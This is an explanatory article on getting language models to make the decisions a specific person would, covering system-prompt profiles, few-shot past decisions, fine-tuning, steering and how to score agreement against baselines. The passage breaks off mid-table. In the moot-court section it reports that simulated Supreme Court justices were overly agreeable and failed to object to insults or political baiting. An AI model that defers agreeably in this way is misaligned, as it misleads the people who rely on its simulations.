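# Prompting, fine-tuning or steering a language model to judge as one person would

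## What it means to make a model judge as one person would

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use such models to answer questions, write software and give opinions. When asked for a judgment, such as whether a foundation should fund a project or which of two patients a medic should treat first, a model tends to give much the same answer whoever is asking. Researchers and companies have been trying to make models decide as one particular person would. They have four main methods: describing the person in the model's instructions, showing the model the person's past decisions, training the model further on the person's record, and altering the numbers inside the model while it runs.

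The model should make the choice that a target person would make in a new case. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) define this task formally in *PERSONAJUDGE* for people who compare pairs of chatbot replies. Given the cases a person has already judged and the label they gave to each, the model must predict the label that person will give to a case outside that record.

When a model is meant to judge as one person would, the correct output is the one that person would give, even if it is neither the best answer nor the average one. In some domains there may be no single best answer. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) uses medical triage for this reason, since experts often disagree about it. The usual way of training models on human preferences pools many raters' preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human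 Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that the result suits an "average user" who matches no real person well. If 60% of raters like direct replies and 40% like caveats, the pooled model learns to be direct. The gap between one person and the consensus can be large. In He and colleagues' study, raters disagreed with the majority label on 20% to 23% of items, and a perfect predictor of the majority scores zero on those items.

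Suppose a grant officer at a foundation has 200 recorded decisions and approves 60% of applications. When the foundation slips old applications back into her pile, she repeats her earlier decision 80% of the time. A faithful model of her should reject the applications she would reject, even if a panel of her colleagues would fund them or she would be making a mistake.

### The decision profile

The model needs some record of her judgment to work from. This record, the decision profile, comes in three main forms.

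The shortest is a set of scores on named attributes. Hu and colleagues used six, each set to high or low: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care (staying with the current patient), moral desert and utilitarianism. For the grant officer, the profile might read "risk aversion high, deference to the rulebook low". Anyone can read and edit such a profile, but somebody has to pick the attributes, and a word like "high" leaves a lot undecided when two attributes favor different choices. In Hu and colleagues' test, the scenario writers, not real medics, decided which choice counted as "high fairness". A model's score on their test therefore measures how well it follows an attribute, not whether the attribute captures a person.

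A second form is the person's past decisions, along with any reasons given for them. For the officer, this means the 200 applications, her verdicts on them and any notes in the file.

The third form is interviews and writings. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, producing transcripts of roughly 6,500 words, and also collected survey answers. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters in all. (A "digital twin" is a model set up to answer as one real person.) This material is broad, but most of it is not about the decision at hand. Park and colleagues estimated that the interviews stated the answers to about 10% of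 survey items and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. For the remaining half, the model had to rely mostly on what it had learned about people in general.

### Where a profile can enter a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text it has been given or has written so far, including instructions, documents and the conversation. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses numbers called weights to compute new lists from the old ones. The lists passed between layers are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the model picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use, while the activations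 change with each input.

This gives a builder four places to put a profile:

- **The system prompt**, a set of standing instructions that the model reads every time it answers. A description of the officer goes here.
- **Solved cases in the context**, known as few-shot examples: a number of her past applications, each with her verdict. Models can pick up a pattern from such examples with no change to their weights, an ability that researchers call in-context learning.
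- **The weights.** Fine-tuning is further training, here on the officer's record. A common economy is the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that the builder trains while leaving the original model frozen.
- **The activations.** In activation steering the builder adds a vector *v* to the activations *h* at some layer while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. The vector might stand for caution, and the multiplier *α* sets the strength.

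The places are not exclusive, and a builder can, for instance, fine-tune a model and also give it a description.

### Scoring a model of the grant officer

The natural measure is how often the model agrees with the person on decisions it has not seen. Because people do not always repeat their own judgements, researchers often report normalised accuracy, which is the model's agreement with a person divided by the person's agreement with themselves on a retest. The officer agrees with herself only 80% of the time, so if the model agrees with her on 64% of unseen cases, its normalised accuracy is 64/80, or 0.80.

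But a program that always outputs "approve" matches her judgement in 60% of cases, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 0.75. The score from always predicting the target person's most frequent answer is called the majority baseline.

| Predictor | Agreement with the officer | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a random 60% of applications | 52% | 0.65 |
| Always says "approve" | 60% | 0.75 |
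| The model | 64% | 0.80 |
| The officer herself, on a retest | 80% | 1.00 |

The model scores 64%, which is four points above the majority baseline and 16 points below the officer's own consistency. Even the four-point gain is doubtful, because the standard error on the model's score would be about 3.4 points if all 200 of her decisions were used as test cases, leaving none for the profile. The top row of the table also shows that a model can match her approval rate exactly while its decisions give no information about which applications she approves.

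The figures in this example are close to real ones. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the public dataset behind Peng and colleagues' work, people's agreement with themselves averaged 81.7% over 17 tasks. Park and colleagues found 79.5% agreement when people retook the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, after two weeks. In the same study, picking the sample's most common answer to each question matched individuals 59.3% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.75 with no information about any individual. A model given only demographic facts reached only 60.4%. With interviews and survey answers together, it reached 72.8%, or 0.92 when normalised, which is about two thirds of the way from the most common answer to the retest. This is a much stronger result than the imaginary officer's, but readers can see that only because the paper reports the baseline alongside the headline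 figure.

Normalised figures are easily misread when quoted without their baseline. The first version of Park and colleagues' work became known for an accuracy of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that this was 85% of the participants' own consistency, not a raw rate of agreement.

The retest rate is better read as a measure of how noisy the officer's decisions are than as a ceiling on accuracy, because a model can exceed it. Suppose she has a settled leaning on every application and departs from it at random with probability *q*. Two of her decisions on the same application then conflict with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If that probability is 0.20, *q* is about 0.11, so a model that always predicted her leaning would agree with her 89% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.11.

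### What knowing this person adds

A model could beat the majority baseline by a wide margin without learning anything specific to the officer, because twenty applications already decided by any competent officer would teach it roughly what a fundable proposal looks like. To test for this, the tester uses a shuffled-person control, running the same model on the same cases with somebody else's profile. The drop in agreement is supposed to show how much knowing this officer adds.

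A system can pass this control and fail the simpler one. He and colleagues found that a rater's own examples beat other raters' examples by 2.8 and 4.4 percentage points on two tasks, so the examples did carry information specific to the rater. Yet their system did not reliably beat always predicting the label each rater used most. On average it was 1.9 points worse on one task and 4.2 points better on the other, and that gain was within the noise.

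The control can also mislead. If the other officer reviews medical research and ours reviews theatre festivals, the swap changes the subject matter as well as the person. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) found that most of a model's apparent knowledge of the user was knowledge of the topic. The model sorted news articles into categories using six earlier articles from the user's history. Replacing that history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while replacing it with a similar user's lowered it by only 3.6. When the histories contained only six category labels, swapping in a random user's still produced 86% of the original drop.

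Including a user's history raised the score by 4.8 points compared with hiding it from the same model, but by only 2.3 points compared with a model trained without histories. A model trained with histories does badly when the history is missing and worse when it is wrong. Given a random user's history, it scored 7.9 points below the model trained without histories. For users who were absent from the training data, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's shrank to 0.65 points, with an interval that includes zero.

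Sorting news leaves little room for personal judgment, so these small numbers should not be applied to grant decisions, though the same trap exists there. A convincing test of the officer's model would compare its results using her profile with its results using the profile of a colleague who handles similar applications, and with the results of a model built to work without a profile. It would also report the majority baseline.

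### Accuracy and correlation across people

With profiles for many people, a tester can also check whether the model gets the differences between them right. Peng and colleagues report two measures whose results diverge here. For answers on a scale, they calculate accuracy by dividing the average distance between the model's and the person's answers by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Their correlation measures, for each question separately, whether the people who gave higher answers are also the people for whom the model gave higher answers.

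Their illustration also works for grants. Suppose our officer gives an application 2 out of 7 and a colleague gives it 4. One model predicts 3 for both. Another predicts 3 for her and 5 for the colleague. Each prediction is off by one point, so the two models are equally accurate, but only the second model's predictions reflect that she is stricter than her colleague.

Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, Peng and colleagues found an accuracy of 0.748 for models with the full profile. Random answers scored 0.629, the same model with no personal information 0.734, and the model with 14 demographic facts 0.746. On this measure 500 answers bought almost nothing over a census form. The correlations were 0.08 with no personal information, 0.145 with demographics and about 0.20 with the full profile, so the detail did help to tell people apart, though not by much. (Some papers instead compute a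 correlation across questions within each person. That number usually comes out far higher, since a model earns much of it by knowing which answers are popular with everybody.)

When a model's answers correlate only weakly with a person's, the model may be predicting how people of that type would answer instead of how that person would. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Their two models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the answers expected from people with those attributes, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the participants' own. The participants' real answers correlated 0.44 with the expected ones, so a statistical forecast from the same attributes would have tracked individuals better than either model. Both models were small. Park and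 colleagues used richer profiles and a stronger model, and their simulations agreed more with the individual than with a demographic stereotype. The failure is therefore not inevitable, but testers have to check for it.

For one target person, the first thing to know is still how closely the model's judgments agree with hers on her own cases, compared with the baselines. Correlation across people is a check on whether her profile contributes anything to the model's judgments.

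### Who wants such models, and the quarrel over "digital twin"

Executives are the most visible customers. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) listed Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Eric Yuan of Zoom and the investor Keith Rabois among those with AI replicas, which startups build from writings, talks and meetings. Many of these replicas only speak for their owner, but the consultant Mark Thomas, in IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*, describes finance and risk chiefs who use twins to help them make decisions. Thomas's own twin is allowed to make certain decisions but must pass anything above a threshold to a human. Hospitals are interested in predicting which treatment a patient would choose when the patient can no longer say, and builders of AI evaluations would like to simulate individual raters where they now rely on a consensus.

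Some ethicists object to the name "digital twin". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, trace it to engineering, where it means a model of a physical system that is continuously updated with sensor data. A language model built from someone's archive stays fixed while the person changes. The three authors consider what else the metaphor could mean. The system might produce outputs that people who know the person would recognise as that person's. More demandingly, it might have the person's memories and act as one coherent agent across work and private life. Or it might have something like the person's conscious experience. They conclude that current systems meet none of these standards, and that the label encourages misplaced trust among grieving relatives and patients.

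Their evidence against even the first reading is mainly one experiment, in which experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett could largely tell his answers from those of a model fine-tuned on his work. That is weak support for a claim about all current systems. The experiment also tests whether prose is recognisable, and a model could write exactly like the grant officer but fund different applications.

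Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, defend the word "twin" on the ground that twins resemble each other but are plainly different people. They consider a system that impersonates its original a failure. Annoni and colleagues agree that twins are separate people, but disagree with them about how much likeness the word implies. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) avoids this dispute by arguing that regulation should depend on whether a system makes claims about a particular person's mind and acts on them, whatever the vendor calls it. The grant officer's model would meet that test.

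### Four questions for the four methods

Advocates of the four methods disagree mostly about four things, including control, distribution shift and trait leakage. Control is the ability to adjust one trait by a small amount and leave the rest alone, for example by making the model slightly more cautious when the officer becomes so after a bad year. Distribution shift occurs when new cases differ from those behind the profile, and the model may no longer match the officer's judgement if the foundation starts funding a field she has never reviewed. Trait leakage is a change in behaviour that nobody asked for. A model made stricter about budgets might also become curt with applicants, or less honest.

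Andersson and Elmqvist point out that a colleague who doubts a twin's answer cannot tell from outside whether the profile is wrong, the model has malfunctioned, or the colleague does not know what the person thinks. How well an auditor can separate these explanations depends a good deal on whether the profile is stored in a readable prompt, a set of weights or a vector.

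## The case for describing the person in a system prompt

A written description is the easiest of the four methods to try because it requires no training. The grant officer can draft hers in an afternoon and correct any mistakes she finds in it, and each change takes effect with the next application. The method also works on closed models, whose owners sell access but don't release the weights. Outsiders cannot steer such a model's activations, and they can fine-tune it only if the owner offers that service.

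A written description can also be moved from one model to another. Park and colleagues put their participants' interviews into GPT-4o for the 2024 version of their work, and gave the same transcripts to Claude Opus 5.5 for the November 2026 version. A LoRA adapter or a steering vector fits only the model it was made for, so a builder using either would have had to make a new one.

The model gives each possible decision *a* a probability *P*(*a* | *s*, *x*), where *s* is the case and *x* is the profile. For a given case, only *x* changes from one person to the next. The method works if replacing the officer's profile with a colleague's shifts the probabilities in the direction in which the two officers actually differ. It fails if the model would have given the same answer without a profile, and the main objection to prompting is that this happens often.

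### From attributes to instructions

Hu and colleagues build the shortest kind of profile. For each of their six attributes, they write a definition and describe how someone high or low in it behaves. They define risk aversion, for instance, as a tendency to avoid uncertainty, and say that a person high in it may accept a somewhat worse expected result if the best and worst outcomes are closer together. They put this text in the system prompt and present the case after it. The model must write out its reasoning before it names a choice. The approach is "zero-shot", meaning the prompt contains no solved cases.

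For the grant officer, a prompt on the same plan might read:

> Decide each grant application as this officer would, even if you or a typical panel would decide otherwise. She is highly risk-averse and prefers a project with a modest but likely result to one with a large but doubtful result. She has little deference to the rulebook and waives a formal requirement when the applicant gives a good reason. If these traits conflict, she chooses caution, and she never waives a rule that protects the foundation's money. She approves about six applications in ten. Explain in two or three sentences how she would weigh this application, then answer "approve" or "reject".

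The fourth line settles a question that the two scores leave open. The line about her approval rate is less useful, because a model that sees one application at a time can use it only as a hint about how strict she is.

### Results in medical triage

Cognitive scientists wrote the 62 triage scenarios so that the decision in each one depends on a single attribute. In one, a medic has loaded a wounded man into an ambulance with room for one patient, then learns that the man is an armed robber and that the clerk he shot is inside the store in equally serious condition. With "continuing care" set to high, Llama 2 13B, a small open model, answered that the medic should keep the robber aboard because his treatment had already begun, and suggested calling a second ambulance for the clerk.

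A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the choice labeled with the target level. Without a profile, the model's choices cannot depend on the target, so its scores for high and low targets average 50%. With the attribute prompt, Llama 2 13B scored 79.6% for high targets and 76.1% for low ones.

Hu and colleagues then added a voting scheme. They ran each scenario five times with the prompt for the target level and five times with the prompt for the opposite level. A choice gains a point whenever it comes up under the first prompt and loses one whenever it comes up under the second:

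score(*a*) = *n*<sub>target</sub>(*a*) − *n*<sub>opposite</sub>(*a*)

Suppose the model leans towards option A whatever the profile. It picks A in three of the five target runs and in all five opposite runs. A majority vote over the target runs would choose A. Subtracting the opposite runs cancels the model's own leaning, giving A a score of 3 − 5 = −2 and B a score of 2 − 0 = 2, so B wins. Five runs with the target prompt alone did no better than one, so the gain comes from the contrast rather than the repetition. The drawback for a real person is that the scheme can turn a mild tendency into a definite decision, and few people sit at either extreme. In the example, the scheme chose B even though the profile changed only two answers out of five.

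In *ALIGN*, the successor project, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same scenarios. They also built software that lets a user swap the model or the target attribute by changing a single setting.

| Study | Model | No profile | Attribute prompt | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Falcon 7B | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 50% | 62% | 75% |
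| | Mistral 7B | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 50% | 78% | 85% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 66% | not tested |
| | Mistral 7B (newer version) | 50% | 75% | not tested |
| | Qwen 2.5 32B | 50% | 75% | not tested |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 49% | 74% | not tested |

The figures average the high and low targets. The prompt did not help Falcon 7B, possibly because of how the model handles system messages. In the second study, a model with 70 billion weights did no better than one with 7 billion, though small differences mean little here. Protocol focus was tested on three scenarios, so one changed answer moves its score by 17 points. The best results in *ALIGN*, 81% and 83%, came from two sizes of Kaleido, a specialized model that rates how relevant a value is to an action and whether the value counts for or against the action.

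Demographic labels raised accuracy much less. When Ravichandran and colleagues gave the same four general models a survey respondent's region, education or income, average accuracy rose by between 0.2 and 6.8 points. For respondents earning $100,000 or more, the label lowered the largest model's accuracy from 70% to 56%. A named value is a much more direct instruction than a census category. The comparison also favors the triage prompts because the scenario writers meant the match between attribute and choice to be obvious to any human reader. The triage results show that most of these models follow a stated value when it clearly decides the case, but a single consideration seldom decides a grant application so clearly.

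### A profile of sixty values

Six attributes can describe a person's reasons only coarsely. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) derived a list of 60 moral values from the reasons that commenters and models gave for their verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum. The models relied heavily on a few of these values, with their ten most common making up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' top ten.

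To widen the range, Russo and colleagues put a weighted profile of these values in the prompt. They estimated how often commenters invoke each value on a given topic, then drew a set of weights that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw stands for one plausible commenter. The method improved the models' alignment with the human answers by 64.3% and the diversity of the values they cited by 13.1%. Models given a commenter's age and gender did slightly worse than the best models given no persona.

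The weights describe a topic's commenters as a group, so the result is not evidence that a model can match a particular person's judgment. The format would also work for one person, with the officer's weights estimated from the reasons in her files. But two hundred short notes are not much material for estimating 60 weights, and many of the values would hardly appear in them.

### Putting the whole interview in the prompt

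At the other extreme, Park and colleagues use a participant's entire interview transcript instead of a set of chosen attributes. They put the transcript in the prompt, instruct the model to imitate that person, and then ask the survey question. Joon Sung Park told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the model is "trying to role-play as the person it just interviewed", and that it also relies on the psychology and social science it learned in training.

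The team identified two ways a transcript leads to an answer. Sometimes the transcript already contains the answer, perhaps in reply to a question on another subject. In other cases the model infers it. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student but says nothing about a workplace supervisor, the model can infer that they probably don't have one.

On the General Social Survey, a model given only the interview reached 69.4% agreement with the participant, nine points more than one given demographic facts. The 2024 version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, found a similar advantage for the interview but a different ranking of the materials.

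| | 2024 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, raw agreement | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Participants' agreement with themselves | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| Interview, normalised | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Demographics, normalised | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Survey answers, normalised | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The 2026 ratios are average agreement divided by average retest agreement, while the 2024 ratios average each person's own ratio, so small differences between the columns mean little. In 2024 the researchers concluded, based on a check of 100 people, that interviews were more effective than surveys. In the new version the two score about the same and provide partly different information. Interviews do better on work, religion and well-being, while surveys do better on attitudes. Combining them adds about three points over either alone.

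The interview may not need to last the full two hours. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, agreement fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This suggests that a half-hour interview with a busy officer might capture much of what a two-hour one would, although nobody has tested this on professional decisions.

*Twin-2K-500* uses a more extensive survey. Its 2,058 American participants answered 500 questions over three sessions, including personality scales, tests of reasoning and financial knowledge, economic games, classic experiments on biased judgment, and offers of 40 products at random prices. The researchers held back 88 of the questions, covering 17 tasks, and built each person's profile from the rest. They repeated the held-back questions in a fourth session to measure how consistently people answered.

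In the first tests, GPT-4.1-mini received each profile as plain text listing every question, its options and the person's answer. It scored 71.7% on the held-back questions, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for the participants themselves on the retest. Formatting the profile as structured data, asking the model to reason first, or switching to the full GPT-4.1 changed the result by less than two points.

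Those first results look better than they are, because random guessing is easy to beat. The results table has no score for a model without a profile, or for always giving the most common answer. In Peng and colleagues' 19 later studies on the same panel, a model given the full profile scored only about 1.5 points higher than one given no profile. Much of the 12.5-point margin over guessing therefore probably comes from the model's knowledge of people in general.

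### Arranging a long profile

If most of a long profile is irrelevant to the decision, a shorter or better-ordered version might work just as well. The evidence on plain summaries is mixed. Park and colleagues had a model reduce each interview to bullet points that kept the facts but not the participant's way of speaking, and agreement fell by only 0.7 points, to 68.7%. In *Twin-2K-500*, replacing the full answers with a summary led to a drop of 3.7 points.

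Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tested whether the arrangement matters. For 100 people from that dataset, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the survey answers under three headings. "Background" covers who the person is and what they know and believe. "Decision procedure" covers how they reason, such as how they handle uncertainty and what errors they make on reasoning tests. "Evaluation" covers what they value, including their budget, their risk tolerance and what they have been willing to pay for things. Two newer small models then predicted the held-back answers.

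Using the rewritten profile instead of the raw answers raised accuracy by 1.27 points on one model and 1.19 on the other. Most of the gain came from the evaluation part. Adding it to the other two parts raised accuracy by 1.44 and 1.22 points, while adding the decision procedure to the other two parts made no significant difference. Letting the extracting model speculate more freely did not help, and deleting the section headers had no detectable effect. The three-part profile was significantly better overall than an unstructured profile of equal length on only one of the two models.

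This is thin evidence that a paragraph on what an officer wants to fund would help her prompt more than one on how she thinks. The gains are concentrated in the 40 pricing questions, which make up a third of the scored items, and the evaluation part includes earlier answers about willingness to pay. When Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 tasks equally, the overall advantage over the raw answers stayed significant on only one model.

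### People the model already knows

For a public figure, a name may be enough of a description, since the model's training data includes text about the person. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, used this knowledge to simulate US Supreme Court justices so that lawyers could rehearse their arguments. The simulators receive the facts of a case, the legal question and the argument so far, and generate a particular justice's next remark. The test set comes from 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024.

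The paper compared three prompts. The first gives the justice's name and the setting. The second adds a hand-written profile of the justice's judicial philosophy and political leaning. The third presents the justice as a judge in a student competition, with instructions to criticize logical errors. Other versions let the model search the case files and look up the justice's voting record.

Human readers often found the simulated questions realistic, and the questions covered most of the legal issues raised in the real hearings. But they fell into fewer types than the justices' own questions. The simulators were also too agreeable. In some tests, the researchers changed the lawyer's last remark so that the lawyer insulted the court, baited the justice politically or began arguing for the other side. The simulators tended not to object, though a real justice would be expected to.

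This design also doesn't measure whether a simulated justice who asks realistic questions would vote as the real one did. The grant officer's model needs that kind of accuracy, because it has to predict her decisions. The model also has no prior information about the officer, so her prompt has to supply everything that a famous name would bring with it.

### When the model reads the profile and does not act on it

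The simulators' agreeableness is one sign that a model's own habits can override a description. *Twin-2K-500* reports clearer ones. One question offers a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of participants refused it, but only 4% of their digital twins did. In a choice between lotteries, the participants split, but every twin took the safer option. If all the twins answer alike where the people differ, the profiles have had no influence on the answer, so in the notation above, *P*(*a* | *s*, *x*) equals *P*(*a* | *s*).

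*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the objection. Kumar and Jurgens collected moral dilemmas in six languages, some modeled on classic psychology experiments and some taken from Reddit, and asked people which of two actions they would choose. Participants also completed two questionnaires, one on moral values and one on cultural values, and wrote a short description of themselves. Three small models then predicted each person's choice from one of four things: the moral scores, the cultural scores, the self-description or the person's choices in other dilemmas.

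The moral scores worked best, with the self-description close behind, but performance was not significantly different from chance. The paper's conclusion that such cues "greatly enhance performance" is hard to reconcile with that result. Past choices did no better on this task, but they did help the models identify which ethical principle lay behind a choice already made, with a score significantly above chance.

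This is a serious result for anyone who plans to describe the officer with a few scores, but it has at least two possible explanations. The models may not have used the scores, or the scores may contain little information about what a person would do in a specific dilemma. Someone who rates equality highly on a questionnaire could still take either side in a quarrel over a brother's school fees. Fitting an ordinary statistical model to the same scores could separate the two explanations. If it also failed, the problem would be the profile rather than the language model.

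Hu and colleagues' results point at least partly towards the second explanation. Their models were about as small, and most of them followed a stated value well when the scenario was built around it. Their test left out the step from a real person to the right value, which Kumar and Jurgens' participants supplied. The triage prompts also described how a person high or low in an attribute behaves, which a questionnaire score alone does not.

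The advocates' best reply comes from Park and colleagues, who measured whether a profile changes the model's answers. For 200 participants, they compared each simulation's survey answers with those of the same model given no information about the person. With a demographic prompt, the simulation matched this generic model 75% of the time and the person only 61% of the time. With the person's interview and survey answers in the prompt, it matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. A rich profile does change a strong model's answers, mostly bringing them closer to the person's.

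That reply holds better for opinions than for choices. Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real money, making decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average across the different profiles. Predicting the average player's choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and the participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Simulations given the richer profiles tracked differences between people less well than those given demographic profiles, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 against 0.56. The researchers attribute the failure to the model playing too much like a rational earner.

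Deciding how to spend a foundation's money resembles those games in some ways, so the officer should not assume that a long interview will carry over to her verdicts. She can at least check whether the model is using her description. Changing "risk aversion: high" to "low" and rerunning 50 old applications takes minutes. If almost no verdicts change, the description is having little effect. If many change, she still has to compare them with her own decisions, because a model can respond strongly to the word "cautious" and still be cautious about different things than she is.

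## The case for showing the model the person's past decisions

A written description can contain only what somebody has put into words. Advocates of few-shot examples argue that people often cannot state their own standards but reveal them when they decide. The grant officer may believe that she cares most about sound budgets, while her file shows that she regularly forgives weak budgets from small theatres. Her 200 recorded verdicts are already available to use as examples.

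In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this claim on 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. Part of their pay could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write well. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

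The model correctly predicted 74% of a person's new choices from 13 of their old ones, 71% from their written instructions and 65% with no information about them. Two old choices worked as well as the instructions, provided the choices were not easy ones. Ellis and Huang also had Claude write a description of each person from the same 13 choices, and these descriptions scored 73%. So the information can be put into words, but most people did not manage to do it. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546.

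Three points is a small advantage, and participants had to spend only a minute on the writing screen. An officer who spends an afternoon writing might do better, but effort alone may not be enough. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people revised labeling instructions several times with no correct labels to check against, and only nine of them improved the model's accuracy.

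The better method also varied from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of Ellis and Huang's participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Participants were not significantly better than chance at picking the agent that suited them, so the officer would do better to test both methods on decisions she has set aside than to trust her impression.

### What the model picks up from examples

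The builder writes out each past case with its verdict in a fixed format, then adds the new case with the verdict missing. For every possible verdict *a* on a new case *s*, the model computes

*P*(*a* | *s*, (*s*₁, *a*₁), …, (*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ))

where each pair is one old case and the person's decision on it. When the model reaches the blank, its layers draw on the activations of the earlier tokens, verdicts included, and an answer that continues the pattern becomes more probable.

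The pattern may be shallow. A model shown eight of the officer's cases could pick up that the answer is a single word, that she approves more often than she rejects, or that she turns down projects with no named leader. Only the last reveals much about her judgment. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, saw models copy how often raters used a label. The raters scored how closely two questions paraphrased each other on a scale from −5 to 5, and one rater gave far more zeros than the others. Models shown ten of that rater's scores also tended to predict many zeros, and they never predicted zero for two raters who seldom used it. How often a rater gives a zero is a real fact about that rater, but anyone could find it by counting the rater's old scores.

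Showing the model more of a person's past decisions helps up to a point. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, won the competition that Ignatev and colleagues had also entered, in which teams predicted individual raters' labels on four language tasks. They filled the prompt with as many of a rater's past labels as would fit, about 16 to 35. On spotting irony, the error rate was 28.9%, against 30.5% with a single example and 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label. But they had also trained their model on the competition's data. Without that training, the same model got 33.6% of the irony labels wrong, which is worse than always giving the most frequent label. On the paraphrase task, the examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement: the average error was 0.129 without training and 0.119 with it, against 0.362 for the most frequent label.

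There are about 55 trillion ways to pick eight cases from the officer's 200, and the simplest is to pick at random. A balanced sample, with four approvals and four rejections, shows the model examples of both verdicts but hides her approval rate, since the prompt would look much the same for an officer who approves 20% of applications. A third option is to retrieve the old cases most similar to the new one. But similarity of text mostly tracks subject matter, and two applications from theatre festivals may be alike in everything except the point that decided them.

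Ignatev and colleagues compared retrieval with a sample that kept each rater's own proportions of labels. Their retrieval rule repeatedly adds the old case *x* with the highest value of

0.7 × (similarity of *x* to the new case) − 0.3 × (similarity of *x* to its nearest match among those already chosen)

The second term keeps out near-duplicates. With GPT-4o and ten examples, the two methods' error scores differed by at most 0.01 on any task. The choice of examples can still matter. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in-context learning as highly sensitive to which examples appear in *Easier to Judge than to Find*. They trained small models to accept or reject randomly drawn sets of examples, which raised average accuracy by up to 3.4% over other learned selection methods. Their tasks were ordinary text classification, where the target was a correct label rather than one person's opinion.

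Ignatev and colleagues had raters' short explanations for two tasks, and adding them lowered GPT-4o's error by 0.01 or 0.02. Longer, spoken explanations have helped more.

### PersonaJudge

PersonaJudge (He et al.), the source of the task definition used earlier, is the most thorough test of this method. In it, 32 professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies, judging which was more helpful in one task and which was more harmless in the other. Each task had 21 annotators, with ten people doing both, and each annotator made 100 judgments per task, for 4,200 in total. They could prefer either reply or stay neutral.

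While they worked, the interface logged their clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards each annotator watched a replay of the session and explained the decisions aloud. The researchers set aside 40 of each person's cases as possible examples and tested on the other 60. They varied three things, with four settings each:

- the content of the examples: judgments alone, judgments with interface logs, judgments with spoken reasons, or all three
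- the number of examples: one, two, four or eight
- the model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 or Amazon Nova Premier

This 4 × 4 × 4 design gives 64 combinations, and He and colleagues ran every test case through all of them.

The model predicts each judgment in two steps. It first predicts whether the annotator would have any preference, using examples split evenly between neutral and non-neutral judgments. If not, the prediction is "neutral". If so, the model uses a second set of examples, split evenly between A and B, to predict which one the annotator would prefer. The first step makes the model consider neutrality, which it otherwise almost never chooses. On the harmlessness task, annotators were neutral 43.9% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was neutral 1.8% of the time without examples and 15.5% with them, which is still far too low.

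| Content of the examples | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments alone | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| With interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| With spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| With both | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasons helped most, and the logs often made results worse. A click is weak evidence of what somebody thought, while a spoken reason such as "this one lectures the user" gives a criterion. Each judgment took under a minute, but explaining it took about five more. Accuracy stopped improving noticeably after four examples, so an officer could try this by explaining a handful of decisions, which would take under an hour.

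The study's best-known figure is a gain of up to 9.9 percentage points over the same model without examples. It comes from one task, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet given eight examples and spoken reasons. The table shows it alongside the majority baseline, calculated here from the differences that He and colleagues report.

| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
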